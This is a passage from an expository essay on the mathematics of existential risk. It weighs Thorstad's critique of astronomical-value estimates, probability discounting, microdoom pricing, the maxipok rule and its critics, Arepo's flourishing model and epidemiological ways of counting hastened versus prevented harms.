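Thorstad also objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the number of catastrophes and the length of the future separately and then multiplied them. A future with many catastrophes is likely to be short, so the two numbers can't vary independently. Ord found this objection more interesting than the one about background risk and wished Thorstad had developed it.

If existential risk comes from many sources and lasts, removing any one source has less long-run benefit. This complicates the common argument that people should work on existential risk because the future will be dangerous. Ord says he made much the same point in *The Precipice*. High risk this century strengthens the case for action if it gives people more risk to remove, but high risk in later centuries weakens it.

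The third mistake is about how many people there will be, so it affects the value of survival but not its probability. Bostrom gets 10¹⁶ lives by assuming a steady population of a billion. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. That would make Bostrom's figure several hundred thousand times too high. Ord replies that extrapolating present fertility for millions of years is probably a worse guide than asking how many people the environment could support. He would add population collapse to the list of scenarios, but he doesn't think it would change the expected value much.

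### How much credence a safe future deserves

Thorstad's recalculation assumes that the risk stays at 20% per century. Ord considers this assumption more contentious than the one it replaces, and much of the disagreement is about it.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that nobody should be nearly certain that risk will stay high. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with almost no risk and, if it could, a world saved from one catastrophe would have only a 10% chance of avoiding all the others on the way there. Multiplying these gives 1%, so later dangers make preventing the first catastrophe 100 times less valuable than it would be if it guaranteed permanent survival.

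The 1% is an estimate of the second factor in the dilution formula. At that value, the action in the standing example raises the probability of lasting survival by 0.05 percentage points, or 500 in a million.

Even a small chance of safety also makes a large difference to the biosecurity estimates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk disappears for a million years after this century, and that otherwise it stays at 20% per century. Under the most favourable version of Model 1, the cost of cutting the risk for this century alone falls from $250 to about $12 per life-year. Under the least favourable version of Model 2, it falls from $3.1 million to about $150,000, which is still far too expensive. Allowing for a safe future can therefore make the programme cost-effective only if biological catastrophe is reasonably likely.

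Bentham's Bulldog thinks a factor of 100 hardly matters, because the possible future population is so large. The post uses an estimate of 10⁵² future people and gives it a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being right. It treats a possible population decline the same way, since a 1% chance that people will fill the available space lowers the expected number by only another factor of 100. A civilisation that destroyed itself within 10,000 years might also create enormous value first.

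Two readers objected in the comments. One thought the argument now needs more premises than the familiar case for reducing existential risk, because it requires a technology that could remove nearly all other risks and people who would use it well. This reader expected many funders to find that less attractive. The other doubted that expected value keeps growing with the size of the reward, since in ordinary life larger promised rewards are usually less likely to be received. This second reader still thought a civilisation spread over several star systems would be extremely hard to destroy.

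One can also avoid a constant rate by dividing the future into two stages. A reader of Thorstad's blog suggested a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years, then a 0.01% chance of surviving for another billion. If people today can affect only the first stage, raising the 1% to 1.01% adds 10⁻⁸ to the probability of surviving both. Bostrom's reduction no longer looks unattainable, even though this model is very pessimistic, with a 99% risk in the next thousand years.

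Thorstad replied that a constant rate can serve as a rough average if the risk doesn't vary much between centuries. He also asked for a reason to expect the risk to fall, given the common view that technology causes most of it and is advancing quickly. In his view, assigning a probability to a model doesn't support the model, because the probability itself needs an argument.

He is right that 10% is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor to restore his result in an expected-value calculation. At a constant risk of 10%, the chance of getting through the next 99 centuries is about 0.003%. A 1% chance of lasting safety is more than 300 times as large, and even a 0.01% chance would contribute more than the constant-risk scenario.

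### Whether the action only postpones the catastrophe

The calculations so far assume that preventing a catastrophe in one period doesn't affect the risk in later ones. Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this assumption. He argues that the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026, which wouldn't make the future astronomically valuable.

Grilo illustrates this with 101 possible futures, numbered from 0 to 100. Future 0 is extinction in 2025, with a value of zero, and future i has a value of 10ⁱ − 1. An action that makes future 0 impossible might move all of its probability to future 1, which has a value of 9. The expected gain is then at most 9, even though future 100 is worth nearly 10¹⁰⁰. He guesses that moving probability between futures gets harder as the difference in their value grows, much as moving an object gets harder with distance.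 He also knows of no action whose estimated effects last more than a few centuries.

A commenter replied that, under the product formula, raising the chance of surviving this year raises the whole product unless the later factors fall by exactly enough to cancel the gain. For that to happen in the running example, the next century's risk would have to rise from 10% to 14.7%. The commenter saw no reason why preventing a catastrophe now should make people worse at preventing one later. Grilo accepted that his view implied higher risks later, but said he didn't expect people to get worse at preventing catastrophes.

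These positions are compatible if nobody knows how fragile the world is. Suppose the world is equally likely to be robust, with no risk of catastrophe, or fragile, with a 20% risk every century forever. The average risk this century is then 10%. An action that halves this century's risk prevents catastrophes only if the world is fragile, and a fragile world that survives this century still faces a 20% risk in every later one, so the probability of lasting forever is 50% with or without the action.

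In this example, the action raises the risk in the second century from 8.9% to 9.5% only because more of the fragile worlds survive to reach it. Someone who multiplied the five-point reduction by the average survivor's chance of permanent safety (56% without the action) would wrongly expect a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

When the long-run risk is uncertain, the second factor in the dilution formula should therefore be the chance of later survival in the cases where the action prevents a catastrophe. That chance may be lower than average, by an amount that depends on the danger. An asteroid on a collision course is mostly bad luck, so a world that deflects it probably has ordinary prospects afterwards. If a last-minute phone call prevents a nuclear war, the governments and weapons that nearly caused it remain, so that world's prospects may be worse than average.

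Grilo's objection is a good one against some actions, but it doesn't show that every action merely postpones disaster. It also makes the second 10% in the argument by Bentham's Bulldog harder to estimate, because that figure has to apply to the worlds that would otherwise have perished.

### Whether one may ignore a tiny change

Dilution may leave an action with only a tiny effect on the long-run probability, but a tiny effect can still matter if enough people stand to benefit. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point about voting in *Correspondence* (1981), replying to writers who held that someone trying to maximise expected benefit should disregard very tiny chances. He took an estimate that one vote has a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With about 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the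 benefit to the average American. Voting was therefore worthwhile if that average benefit was more than half the burden of casting the vote.

Parfit allowed that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But he thought a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million people, because the number of people roughly offsets the small chance. According to Wikisum's reading notes on *Reasons and persons*, Parfit later listed ignoring very small chances as one of five mistakes. Thorstad's title alludes to that list.

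The chances are often much smaller in work on existential risk. *Summary*, a digest of a working paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives her estimates of how much a $10,000 donation would reduce the chance of extinction this century: 1 in 10 billion if spent on AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion if spent on preventing pandemics, and 1 in 33,000 trillion if spent on detecting asteroids. The AI figure assumes that the risk is 0.1% and that a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of it. The same $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets.

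On these assumptions, AI safety saves more lives in expectation if humanity's expected future is at least 265 years. Even a constant 10% risk per century meets this condition, since it gives an expected future of about 1,000 years. So even when dilution removes nearly all of an action's effect on survival over 100 centuries, the action can still have a worthwhile expected benefit in the next few centuries.

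The usual case for ignoring tiny probabilities begins with "Pascal's mugging". A stranger promises an astronomical number of happy days in another dimension in return for a little money. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance he isn't, he can promise enough that paying him has the higher expected value. Petra Kosonen, in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, describes an approach that avoids this conclusion, called probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero.

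There is no agreed threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignored that risk. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different ones. Nicholas Smith defends the weaker position that ignoring small enough probabilities is rationally permissible but not required.

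In the standing example, these thresholds give different answers for different time spans. The action lowers this century's risk by five percentage points, which is above every threshold. It raises the probability of surviving 100 centuries by 1.5 in a million, which Buffon and Condorcet would both treat as zero. Monton would count that increase, along with Kosonen's estimates for AI safety and pandemics, but would ignore Kosonen's estimate for asteroids.

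There is also a practical argument for ignoring probabilities below some threshold. A reader of Kosonen's interview recalled fearing as a child that they would accidentally break an atom and set off a nuclear explosion. Without a habit of dismissing remote possibilities, the reader would have spent a lot of effort trying not to move. This is a good reason to distrust guesses about tiny probabilities, but a weaker reason to ignore a tiny probability calculated from good data.

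Kosonen raises several difficulties for probability discounting:

- **Dividing up outcomes.** The chance that a pandemic destroys humanity this century may be well above the threshold, while the chance that it does so between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055 is far below it. If every hour counts as a separate outcome, a discounter could ignore even a very large total risk.
- **Free chances.** A lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is better than a ticket with no chance. The simplest form of discounting treats them as equally good. Using small probabilities to break ties solves this case but not more complicated ones.
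- **Exploitable preferences.** A version that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes avoids these two problems, but someone who follows it can end up paying for a thing they could have kept for free. It also wouldn't necessarily ignore extinction, since some possible futures are worse than extinction and others are better.

A further difficulty is that small reductions in probability add up. Suppose someone is certain to receive a reward and can repeatedly exchange it for one a thousand times as large, with a 1% lower chance of receiving it, in relative terms. Each exchange looks attractive, but after about 2,060 of them the chance of receiving anything is one in a billion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* attributes an argument of this kind to Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, and responds by applying the discount twice, on the assumption that each change in probability is itself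 below the threshold. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson instead defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good that is certain.

Actions that are ignored individually can also decide the outcome together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and 200,000 crews can each launch an interceptor with a 1-in-100,000 chance of stopping it. If they all launch, the chance of success is about 86%. If each crew ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and launching has a small downside, nobody launches. Kosonen uses an asteroid case like this to present a dilemma for people who ignore small probabilities. If they consider only their own chance of making a difference, their rule leads to disaster. If they consider what everyone could achieve together, they can't dismiss work on existential risk, because the people doing it together have a non-negligible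 chance of success.

Her conservative estimate for a billion dollars of AI safety spending is a reduction of 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, so whether the group's chance is negligible depends on which threshold is used and how much the group spends.

A commenter on *Summary* rejected the appeal to the group, arguing that someone who judges acts by their consequences should compare the options they have. One person can't choose what everyone else does, so on this view the collective probability isn't a property of any of those options. The commenter thought discounting might still be mistaken, but for some other reason. In the asteroid case, a population of discounters would do badly, but a lone crew that knows nobody else will launch has only its own small chance to consider.

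Ord draws a different lesson from the dispute with Thorstad. Because the large expected values come mostly from unlikely futures that last an extremely long time, he suggests that critics might do better to accept those values and question whether people should base decisions on them. Tarsney (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from models in which an action's effects become harder to predict over time. Prioritising the far future does well if one simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible views of the world, its advantage depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

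### Counting millionths of a catastrophe

People who compare projects for reducing existential risk sometimes use the "microdoom", a unit small enough to measure the effect of a single career or grant. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, and a basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, is 100 microdooms. If expanding the AI safety workforce from 350 to 10,000 people would lower existential risk by ten percentage points, and each new person contributed equally, each would avert about ten microdooms.

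Two people who expect 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ future people can still agree on which of two projects is better if they agree on how many microdooms each averts. The unit also makes it easy to estimate the benefit to people alive today. With eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom of extinction within their lifetimes saves 8,000 of them in expectation. At $5,000 per life, a typical cost for the best global health charities, that would be worth $40 million.

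Such a price can mean several things. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review written some years before its publication, NunoSempere (2026) distinguishes the value of what a project saves, the price at which it would match global health work, and the lowest price at which a funder can buy a reduction in risk. Good headphones might be worth $6,000 to someone, but that person shouldn't pay $6,000 if a shop sells them for $500. A funder choosing between existential risk projects likewise needs the lowest available price, and NunoSempere suspects that confusion between these figures has inflated many valuations.

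Proposed prices for reducing the risk by one basis point vary widely. NunoSempere reports one estimate of $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants, and another of $20 billion, apparently meant for comparison with global health. The review's lower threshold is about $5.4 million, which is what funders could pay per basis point if they spent all their money and removed all the risk. It recommends that they eagerly take any opportunity at that price. Its upper threshold is about $3 billion, based on what a worldwide emergency effort might cost, and it advises discarding projects that cost more per basis point.

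A count of microdooms also depends on an assumption about later risk, which people often leave unstated. Two people can agree on how much a project lowers this century's risk and still disagree by a factor of 100 about how many microdooms it averts, because one of them expects the dangerous period to end much sooner.

In the running example, the action averts 50,000 microdooms counting only this century, about 33,000 if all risk ends after five centuries, and 1.5 if risk stays at 10% per century for 100 centuries. If the action cost a billion dollars, the price per basis point would be $2 million, $3 million and $68 billion respectively. The first two prices are below NunoSempere's lower threshold, so a funder should eagerly pay them. The third is more than 20 times the upper threshold.

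## The rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable future

Maxipok is the rule that people should act to minimise the probability that an existential catastrophe ever occurs. Any outcome without such a catastrophe counts as an "OK outcome", no matter how good it is or when it comes about.

In 2003, Bostrom gave utilitarians this advice as the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Ten years later, he offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind.

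### Which catastrophe to avoid

The rule needs an outcome that people could in principle avoid for ever, and human extinction isn't one. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. A rule of minimising the probability that extinction ever occurs would therefore rank all policies as equal.

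Greaves considers replacing it with "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The wording allows for humans evolving into another species or moving to other planets. The probability can be below one because of the word "premature", but she doesn't attach a date to it. In the running example, with a 10% risk in every century, the probability of extinction within a thousand years is 65%. If "premature" means any time before the universe runs down, the probability is barely below one, since the chance of lasting even 100,000 years is less than one in 10⁴⁵.

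Counting only premature extinction also leaves out much of what worries people in this field. A nuclear war might permanently reduce humanity to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might take over the world and never fall. Bostrom and Ord cover such cases by speaking of the destruction of humanity's potential, and Greaves asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future that is still possible, it may never decrease. The best future remains possible under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapsing, and even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could restore humanity atom for atom. On that reading, no existential catastrophe ever happens, so its eventual probability is zero under every policy. That makes the probability useless for comparing policies, just as a probability of one would be.

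Greaves prefers a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. She defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. Under this definition, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapsing qualifies. She adds that the event has to cause the loss. If people discover years later that a regime was impossible to overthrow from the start, the discovery makes the future look much worse, but the catastrophe happened when the regime took power.

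One could drop "expected" and ask whether an event in fact destroys most of the future's value. Nobody could then be sure that a catastrophe had occurred, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may collapse next year. Helping somebody across the road could also count as an existential catastrophe. It slightly changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, and a descendant of one of those children might found a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless, because refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster.

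Greaves's preferred definition depends on when the judgement is made, because the expected value of the future changes as events unfold. In the running example, humanity's expected future as judged today is about a thousand years. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. If every year is equally valuable and the threshold is 50%, extinction is an existential catastrophe only if it comes within about 500 years, which has a probability of 41%. If the threshold is 90%, extinction has to come within a century, which has a probability of 10%. Halving this century's risk lowers the 41% by 3.3 percentage points and the 10% by five.

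But if people judge each extinction from the moment before it happens, every extinction removes all the remaining expected value. That includes the last possible extinction, at the end of the universe, so the eventual probability is one again. The definition works with maxipok only if people keep judging extinctions by today's expectations, and in that case it contains an implicit deadline.

### The argument and its missing premise

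Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, reconstructs the case for maxipok roughly as follows:

1. Humanity's future influence is, in expectation, astronomically great.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If so, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some actions reduce existential risk by amounts that aren't ridiculously small.
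5. If steps 3 and 4 are right, the best action depends mainly on the effects on existential risk.
6. So the best action depends mainly on the effects on existential risk.

The first two steps depend on the enormous future populations in *Astronomical Waste*, but they are compatible with various views of what makes life good. Bostrom allows value to include noble character, meaningful relationships and the appreciation of beauty, provided that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people exist.

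The steps require caring about people who don't exist yet. If only people alive now matter, and they would otherwise die at the usual ages, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom puts that loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't outrank everything else.

Thorstad's objections about later risks apply mostly to step 4. Step 5 holds only if no other way of improving the long-term future seriously rivals reducing existential risk. Bostrom's comparison between a delay and a total loss addresses one rival, faster progress, but not the option of improving the futures in which humanity survives.

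Beckstead therefore rejects step 5 as it stands. He treats an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of a "trajectory change", a lasting change in how the future unfolds. Smaller trajectory changes can come from historical accidents. People type on QWERTY keyboards because the layout suited early typewriters, and a different group of men might have written a different American constitution. Most such accidents won't matter in a million years, but some values or political institutions might last as long as civilisation does.

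Preventing extinction would do more good than making the future a millionth better, but where to spend effort also depends on how hard each task is and how many people are already working on it. Beckstead would replace "existential risk" with "trajectory changes" in steps 4 to 6. He thinks this favours broad measures, such as better education and political systems, because few people can predict which small changes will last.

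Bostrom replied by e-mail that one can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until it becomes something like "do what is best", which is useless. He then supplied the missing premise, that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into "two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. He wrote that extinction divides futures sharply, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time.

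### Saving the future and improving it

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, reject that premise. *Beyond Existential Risk*, the longer version of their argument, splits the value of an action into two parts. Let Px be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the agent takes action x, and let Kx be the expected value of the future if the agent takes x and no catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the action is worth PxKx and the baseline PbKb. The difference between them is

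(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok takes account of Px and ignores Kx.

In their main example, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, refusing the government is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and accepting it is worth 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. With refusal as the baseline, the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, so it does harm overall, but accepting it is still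 the right choice under Maxipok.

The verdict depends on how long the danger would last, so the risk over one century isn't enough to judge a permanent government. Suppose that without the government the same 1% risk would recur in each of the next six centuries and then disappear, and that nearly all the future's value comes later. The chance of getting through all six centuries would be 0.99⁶, or about 94%, and the government would be slightly the better choice.

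The formula also shows that later dangers dilute the value of both kinds of work equally. The action in the standing example raises the chance of survival by 5.6% in relative terms, whatever the later risks. A reform that permanently made surviving futures 5.6% better would be worth the same. If catastrophe is certain eventually, Px and Pb are both zero, and so are both terms. Adding trajectory impact to the measure therefore doesn't solve that problem.

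In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) had already suggested that achieving a truly great future might be the top priority, ahead of avoiding futures worth roughly nothing.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

Maxipok would still be good advice if large trajectory impacts never arose. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that would rule them out "Dichotomy". Under Dichotomy, possible futures form two clusters, one worth little or nothing and one worth a great deal, with very little in between, and no action can move the future outside them. The only large gains would then come from moving probability from the lower cluster to the upper one.

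One reason to believe this is that reasonably good civilisations might keep improving until they were all nearly ideal. If so, a society that achieved 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing their mind.

Another argument for convergence is economic. People tire of luxuries sooner than they tire of causes, so the very rich people of the future may spend most of their wealth on trying to do good. But they could choose mistaken causes, such as building ever more temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires also can never be satisfied across a whole society, as when many people each want to be the richest.

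Value might instead have a ceiling. A hundred billion happy people living freely and peacefully on an unspoilt Earth sounds like most of what anyone could want. Few people would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If the ceiling is about that high, most futures without a catastrophe might come close to it. (It can't be much lower, or the world would already be near it and the long-term future would matter less.)

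Suffering is the main difficulty for this view, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, futures can be bad to any degree and needn't form clusters. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be the best policy. This is a strong objection to a view that limits only goodness, but a weaker one to a view that limits badness too.

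The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than any other. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as the likely alternatives, a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison.

The evidence on this is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, but they warn against arguing from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, since cars are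 also a tiny fraction of possible arrangements and General Motors still makes them.

Their most convincing argument applies even if valorium exists. Several groups may divide the resources of space, and only some may use them well. If half the resources go to groups that use them badly, the future is worth about half of what it could have been. People today might be able to shift the shares a little, which would be a trajectory impact. The argument works best if a few large powers divide everything between them. With thousands of independent groups, the good and bad uses might average out to a value that nobody could change much.

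Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, the view that futures form two clusters. Someone unsure whether futures form two clusters or a smooth spread should expect a mixture of the two, which gives substantial probability to futures of middling value. This argument fails if the best futures are far more valuable on the two-cluster view, because that view then dominates the average. MacAskill and Assadi distrust this reply, since one can always invent another theory on which the best futures are even more valuable.

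### Whether other effects last

Another defence of maxipok is that nothing short of an existential catastrophe changes the future permanently. The effects of wars, empires and moral fashions fade, so over a long enough future Kx ends up equal to Kb.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule. If even a global tyranny eventually fades, only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, so people should maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. Preventing an AI takeover would lose its priority under this rule, because a civilisation of AIs that humans had built would still count as human-originating. The end of the universe is also a problem again, because unless the rule sets a date that civilisation must survive until, the probability of survival is zero whatever anyone does.

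They also doubt that everything else washes out. They think that civilisation is at least as likely to enter a "lock-in" this century as to go extinct. A lock-in is a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they describe two ways it could happen:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI).** AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Software can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against earlier versions.
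- **Space settlement.** If a group that holds a star system can defend it even against much stronger attackers, the first division of the stars may be permanent.

Earlier and shorter events could then matter forever. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and use AGI developed during those twenty years to make the regime permanent.

A regime, like a civilisation, has a chance of lasting for ever only if its risk of breaking down falls quickly enough. Exact copies and backups are a reason to expect a low risk, but a system that keeps learning about the world might come to interpret its constitution differently. So anyone who doubts that existential risk could fall almost to zero and stay there has a similar reason to doubt permanent lock-in. But a lock-in lasting millions of years would still have a very large trajectory impact.

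### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

We should judge a rule of thumb by whether it gives better advice overall than the other rules people could actually follow, so a single bad recommendation doesn't refute it. The world government example shows that maxipok can go wrong, but Bostrom never claimed that it couldn't. In his e-mail to Beckstead, he accepts that values and international coordination might affect the long-term future by degrees, and that a careful analysis should take this into account.

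Judged this way, maxipok doesn't need Dichotomy to hold in full. It would be enough if most foreseeable permanent changes either did little damage or destroyed more than, say, nine-tenths of the future's value and so counted as existential catastrophes. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Rival governments could promise not to destroy the world while disagreeing about nearly everything else, but it is much harder to imagine them agreeing on which values to make permanent.

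*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a stronger claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. The paper proposes working instead on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as settling the legal rights of digital beings or the rules for dividing up space. The list is sensible, but choosing between a treaty on space and a biosecurity programme still requires an estimate of Kx − Kb. Estimates of Px − Pb are already little better than guesses, and there is even less evidence for estimating Kx − Kb. This gives even people who accept most of the critique a practical reason to keep maxipok for some decisions.

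### The probability of eventual flourishing

Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, judges actions by the probability of reaching a good outcome, rather than of avoiding a bad one. Arepo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines flourishing as becoming "stably interstellar", which means living around other stars for much of the time until the universe becomes uninhabitable. An action's score is how much it changes the probability that this ever happens.

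The aim is to account for catastrophes that destroy civilisation without killing everyone. Arepo found a fair amount of research on whether the survivors would regain modern technology, but almost none on whether they would then advance beyond it. That might be harder for them than for people today, because earlier civilisations would have used up the most accessible fuels and minerals. Arepo compares this to picking apples from a tall tree, where each civilisation takes the lowest fruit and the next one needs a longer ladder.

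In the simplest version of the model, civilisation has a constant risk r of collapse each year and needs N years to get from the first civilisation-destroying weapons to the stars. Its chance of success is

(1 − r)^N.

Arepo dates the start of the dangerous period to 1945, so 80 of the N years have already passed. If the whole crossing takes 155 years and the risk is 0.3% a year, the present civilisation has an 80% chance of completing it. A civilisation that had to start again would face the whole crossing, lengthened by a "friction" factor for the missing resources. Its chance is 52% if the factor is 1.4 and 16% if it is 4. With a factor of 4, a collapse today is about four-fifths as bad as extinction, even if survivors are certain to regain modern technology.

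This measure avoids the trap of certainty because the dangerous period ends. If flourishing took five centuries to reach in the running example, the action would raise the probability of reaching it by 3.3 percentage points, the same amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe when all risk ends after five centuries.

The measure can also fail in the opposite direction. If there is no friction, humanity never goes extinct and it can rebuild as often as necessary, then flourishing is certain over unlimited attempts, and a collapse has no effect on its probability. With a 0.3% annual risk of collapse, each new civilisation has a 63% chance of completing a 155-year crossing, so the chance that at least one of the first five succeeds is 99%. Friction removes this certainty. If each collapse makes the next crossing four times as long, the third civilisation's chance is below 0.1%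 and later ones have practically none, so the chances add up to a finite total.

Speed matters much more in this model than in Bostrom's argument, because a delay also prolongs the danger. With 75 years left and a risk of 0.3% a year, a delay of about four years is as bad as losing one percentage point of the chance of an acceptable future, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's argument. Shortening the remaining time by a fifth would be worthwhile even if it raised the yearly risk by almost a quarter. Arepo concludes that faster technological progress is desirable, other things being equal, and possibly even if it raises the risk of catastrophe.

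Almost anything can affect r, N or friction. Burning coal, for example, leaves less of it for a later civilisation. Arepo also makes a long-term case for bed nets, since an early death wastes the resources that went into raising the person. But no collapse short of extinction eliminates the chance of flourishing, so none destroys humanity's potential in the strict sense. Arepo therefore writes that on this way of thinking "nothing and everything is an existential risk".

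That improves on maxipok in one respect, because nobody has to decide whether a disaster is bad enough to count as existential. A partial loss of prospects counts as a partial loss. But every action now needs an estimate of its tiny effect on a very distant outcome, and Arepo admits that friction is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. With a risk of 0.3% a year and a 155-year crossing, raising friction from 1.4 to 16 reduces a second civilisation's chance from 52% to practically nothing.

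The other inputs are also rough. The 155 years come from a forecast about a self-sustaining colony on Mars, which would fall far short of settling other stars. Arepo's highest figure for the yearly risk, 1.6%, is based on guesses about how close the world came to nuclear war in a few famous incidents. Arepo provides an interactive graph for readers who prefer to use their own numbers. More elaborate calculators, from an earlier series of posts, treat history as a sequence of states, from preindustrial to interstellar, with a probability for each move forwards or backwards. These tools make it easier to see where people disagree, but they don't provide the missing evidence.

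In a comment on the essay, Michael Dickens welcomed the attention to collapse but disputed Arepo's conclusion that preventing it is almost as urgent as preventing extinction. He said this depends on the numbers, and he thought extinction matters considerably more. Arepo agreed that a proper comparison would be extremely hard to model. Among other things, it would have to consider whether a safe AI would protect civilisation permanently or only until someone built the next one.

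The measure also still treats flourishing as all or nothing. Arepo deliberately treats the quality of future lives as constant, and notes that a better definition would allow for degrees of success. Without them, the measure favours the strong world government for the same reason as maxipok does. The government makes an interstellar future more likely, and the 5% loss of value in that future doesn't count.

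## Hastening and preventing: comparing with what would have happened otherwise

If we judge an action only by whether an outcome ever occurs, we give it no credit for delaying the outcome and no blame for hastening it. Death is the clearest case, because everyone dies eventually. A vaccine and a murder both leave the probability that a person ever dies at one. Epidemiologists have had to find a way around this because courts and governments keep asking them how many deaths a hazard has caused.

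Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, point out that this question has two meanings. Suppose researchers follow a group of people for 20 years after a dose of radiation. An excess case is a person who falls ill within the 20 years and would not have done so in that time without the radiation. An etiologic case is a person whose illness the radiation helped to cause, even if it only made the illness start earlier. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but someone who falls ill in year 8 instead of year 13 because of the radiation is only an etiologic case.

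The excess cases, as a share of the exposed group, equal the cumulative risk with the exposure minus the cumulative risk without it. If follow-up never ends, that difference becomes ΔE.

### Leukaemia, rabies and machine guns

In Greenland and Robins's main example, 24 soldiers exposed to a nuclear weapons test develop leukaemia within 20 years, six of them in the last five years. The radiation may have made each case occur five years early. In that case, without the radiation, the last six cases would have occurred after the 20 years ended, and the other 18 would still have occurred within them. Six of the 24 cases are therefore excess, but all 24 are etiologic because the radiation hastened each one.

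Alternatively, the radiation may have caused a harmful mutation in six soldiers and had no effect on the rest. Then the six excess cases are also the six etiologic cases. Even a perfect comparison group would show only that 18 cases were expected without the radiation, which is consistent with both explanations.

This matters in court. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposed rule that would pay victims in full if the probability that the exposure caused their disease was above 50%, and nothing otherwise. In the first story, that probability is 100%, so all 24 soldiers would be paid. In the second, it is 25% for a soldier picked at random, so none would be paid, including the six whom the radiation made ill.

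The gap between the number of etiologic deaths and the number of excess deaths grows with the length of the follow-up. Overt rabies was always fatal before modern life support, so it killed every American born in 1860 who developed it, and all of those deaths are etiologic. But 120 years after infection, all of these people would have been dead even without rabies, so there are no excess deaths.

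The same happens in the standing example, where the action stops a catastrophe this century in five of every 100 possible worlds. After 100 centuries, nearly all of those five have had a later catastrophe, but the action still delayed catastrophe in all five. Grilo's complaint that preventing extinction may only postpone it is therefore partly fair. The rabies example shows why "only" is the wrong word, since a person who recovers from an infection at 20 and dies at 80 has also postponed death, by 60 years.

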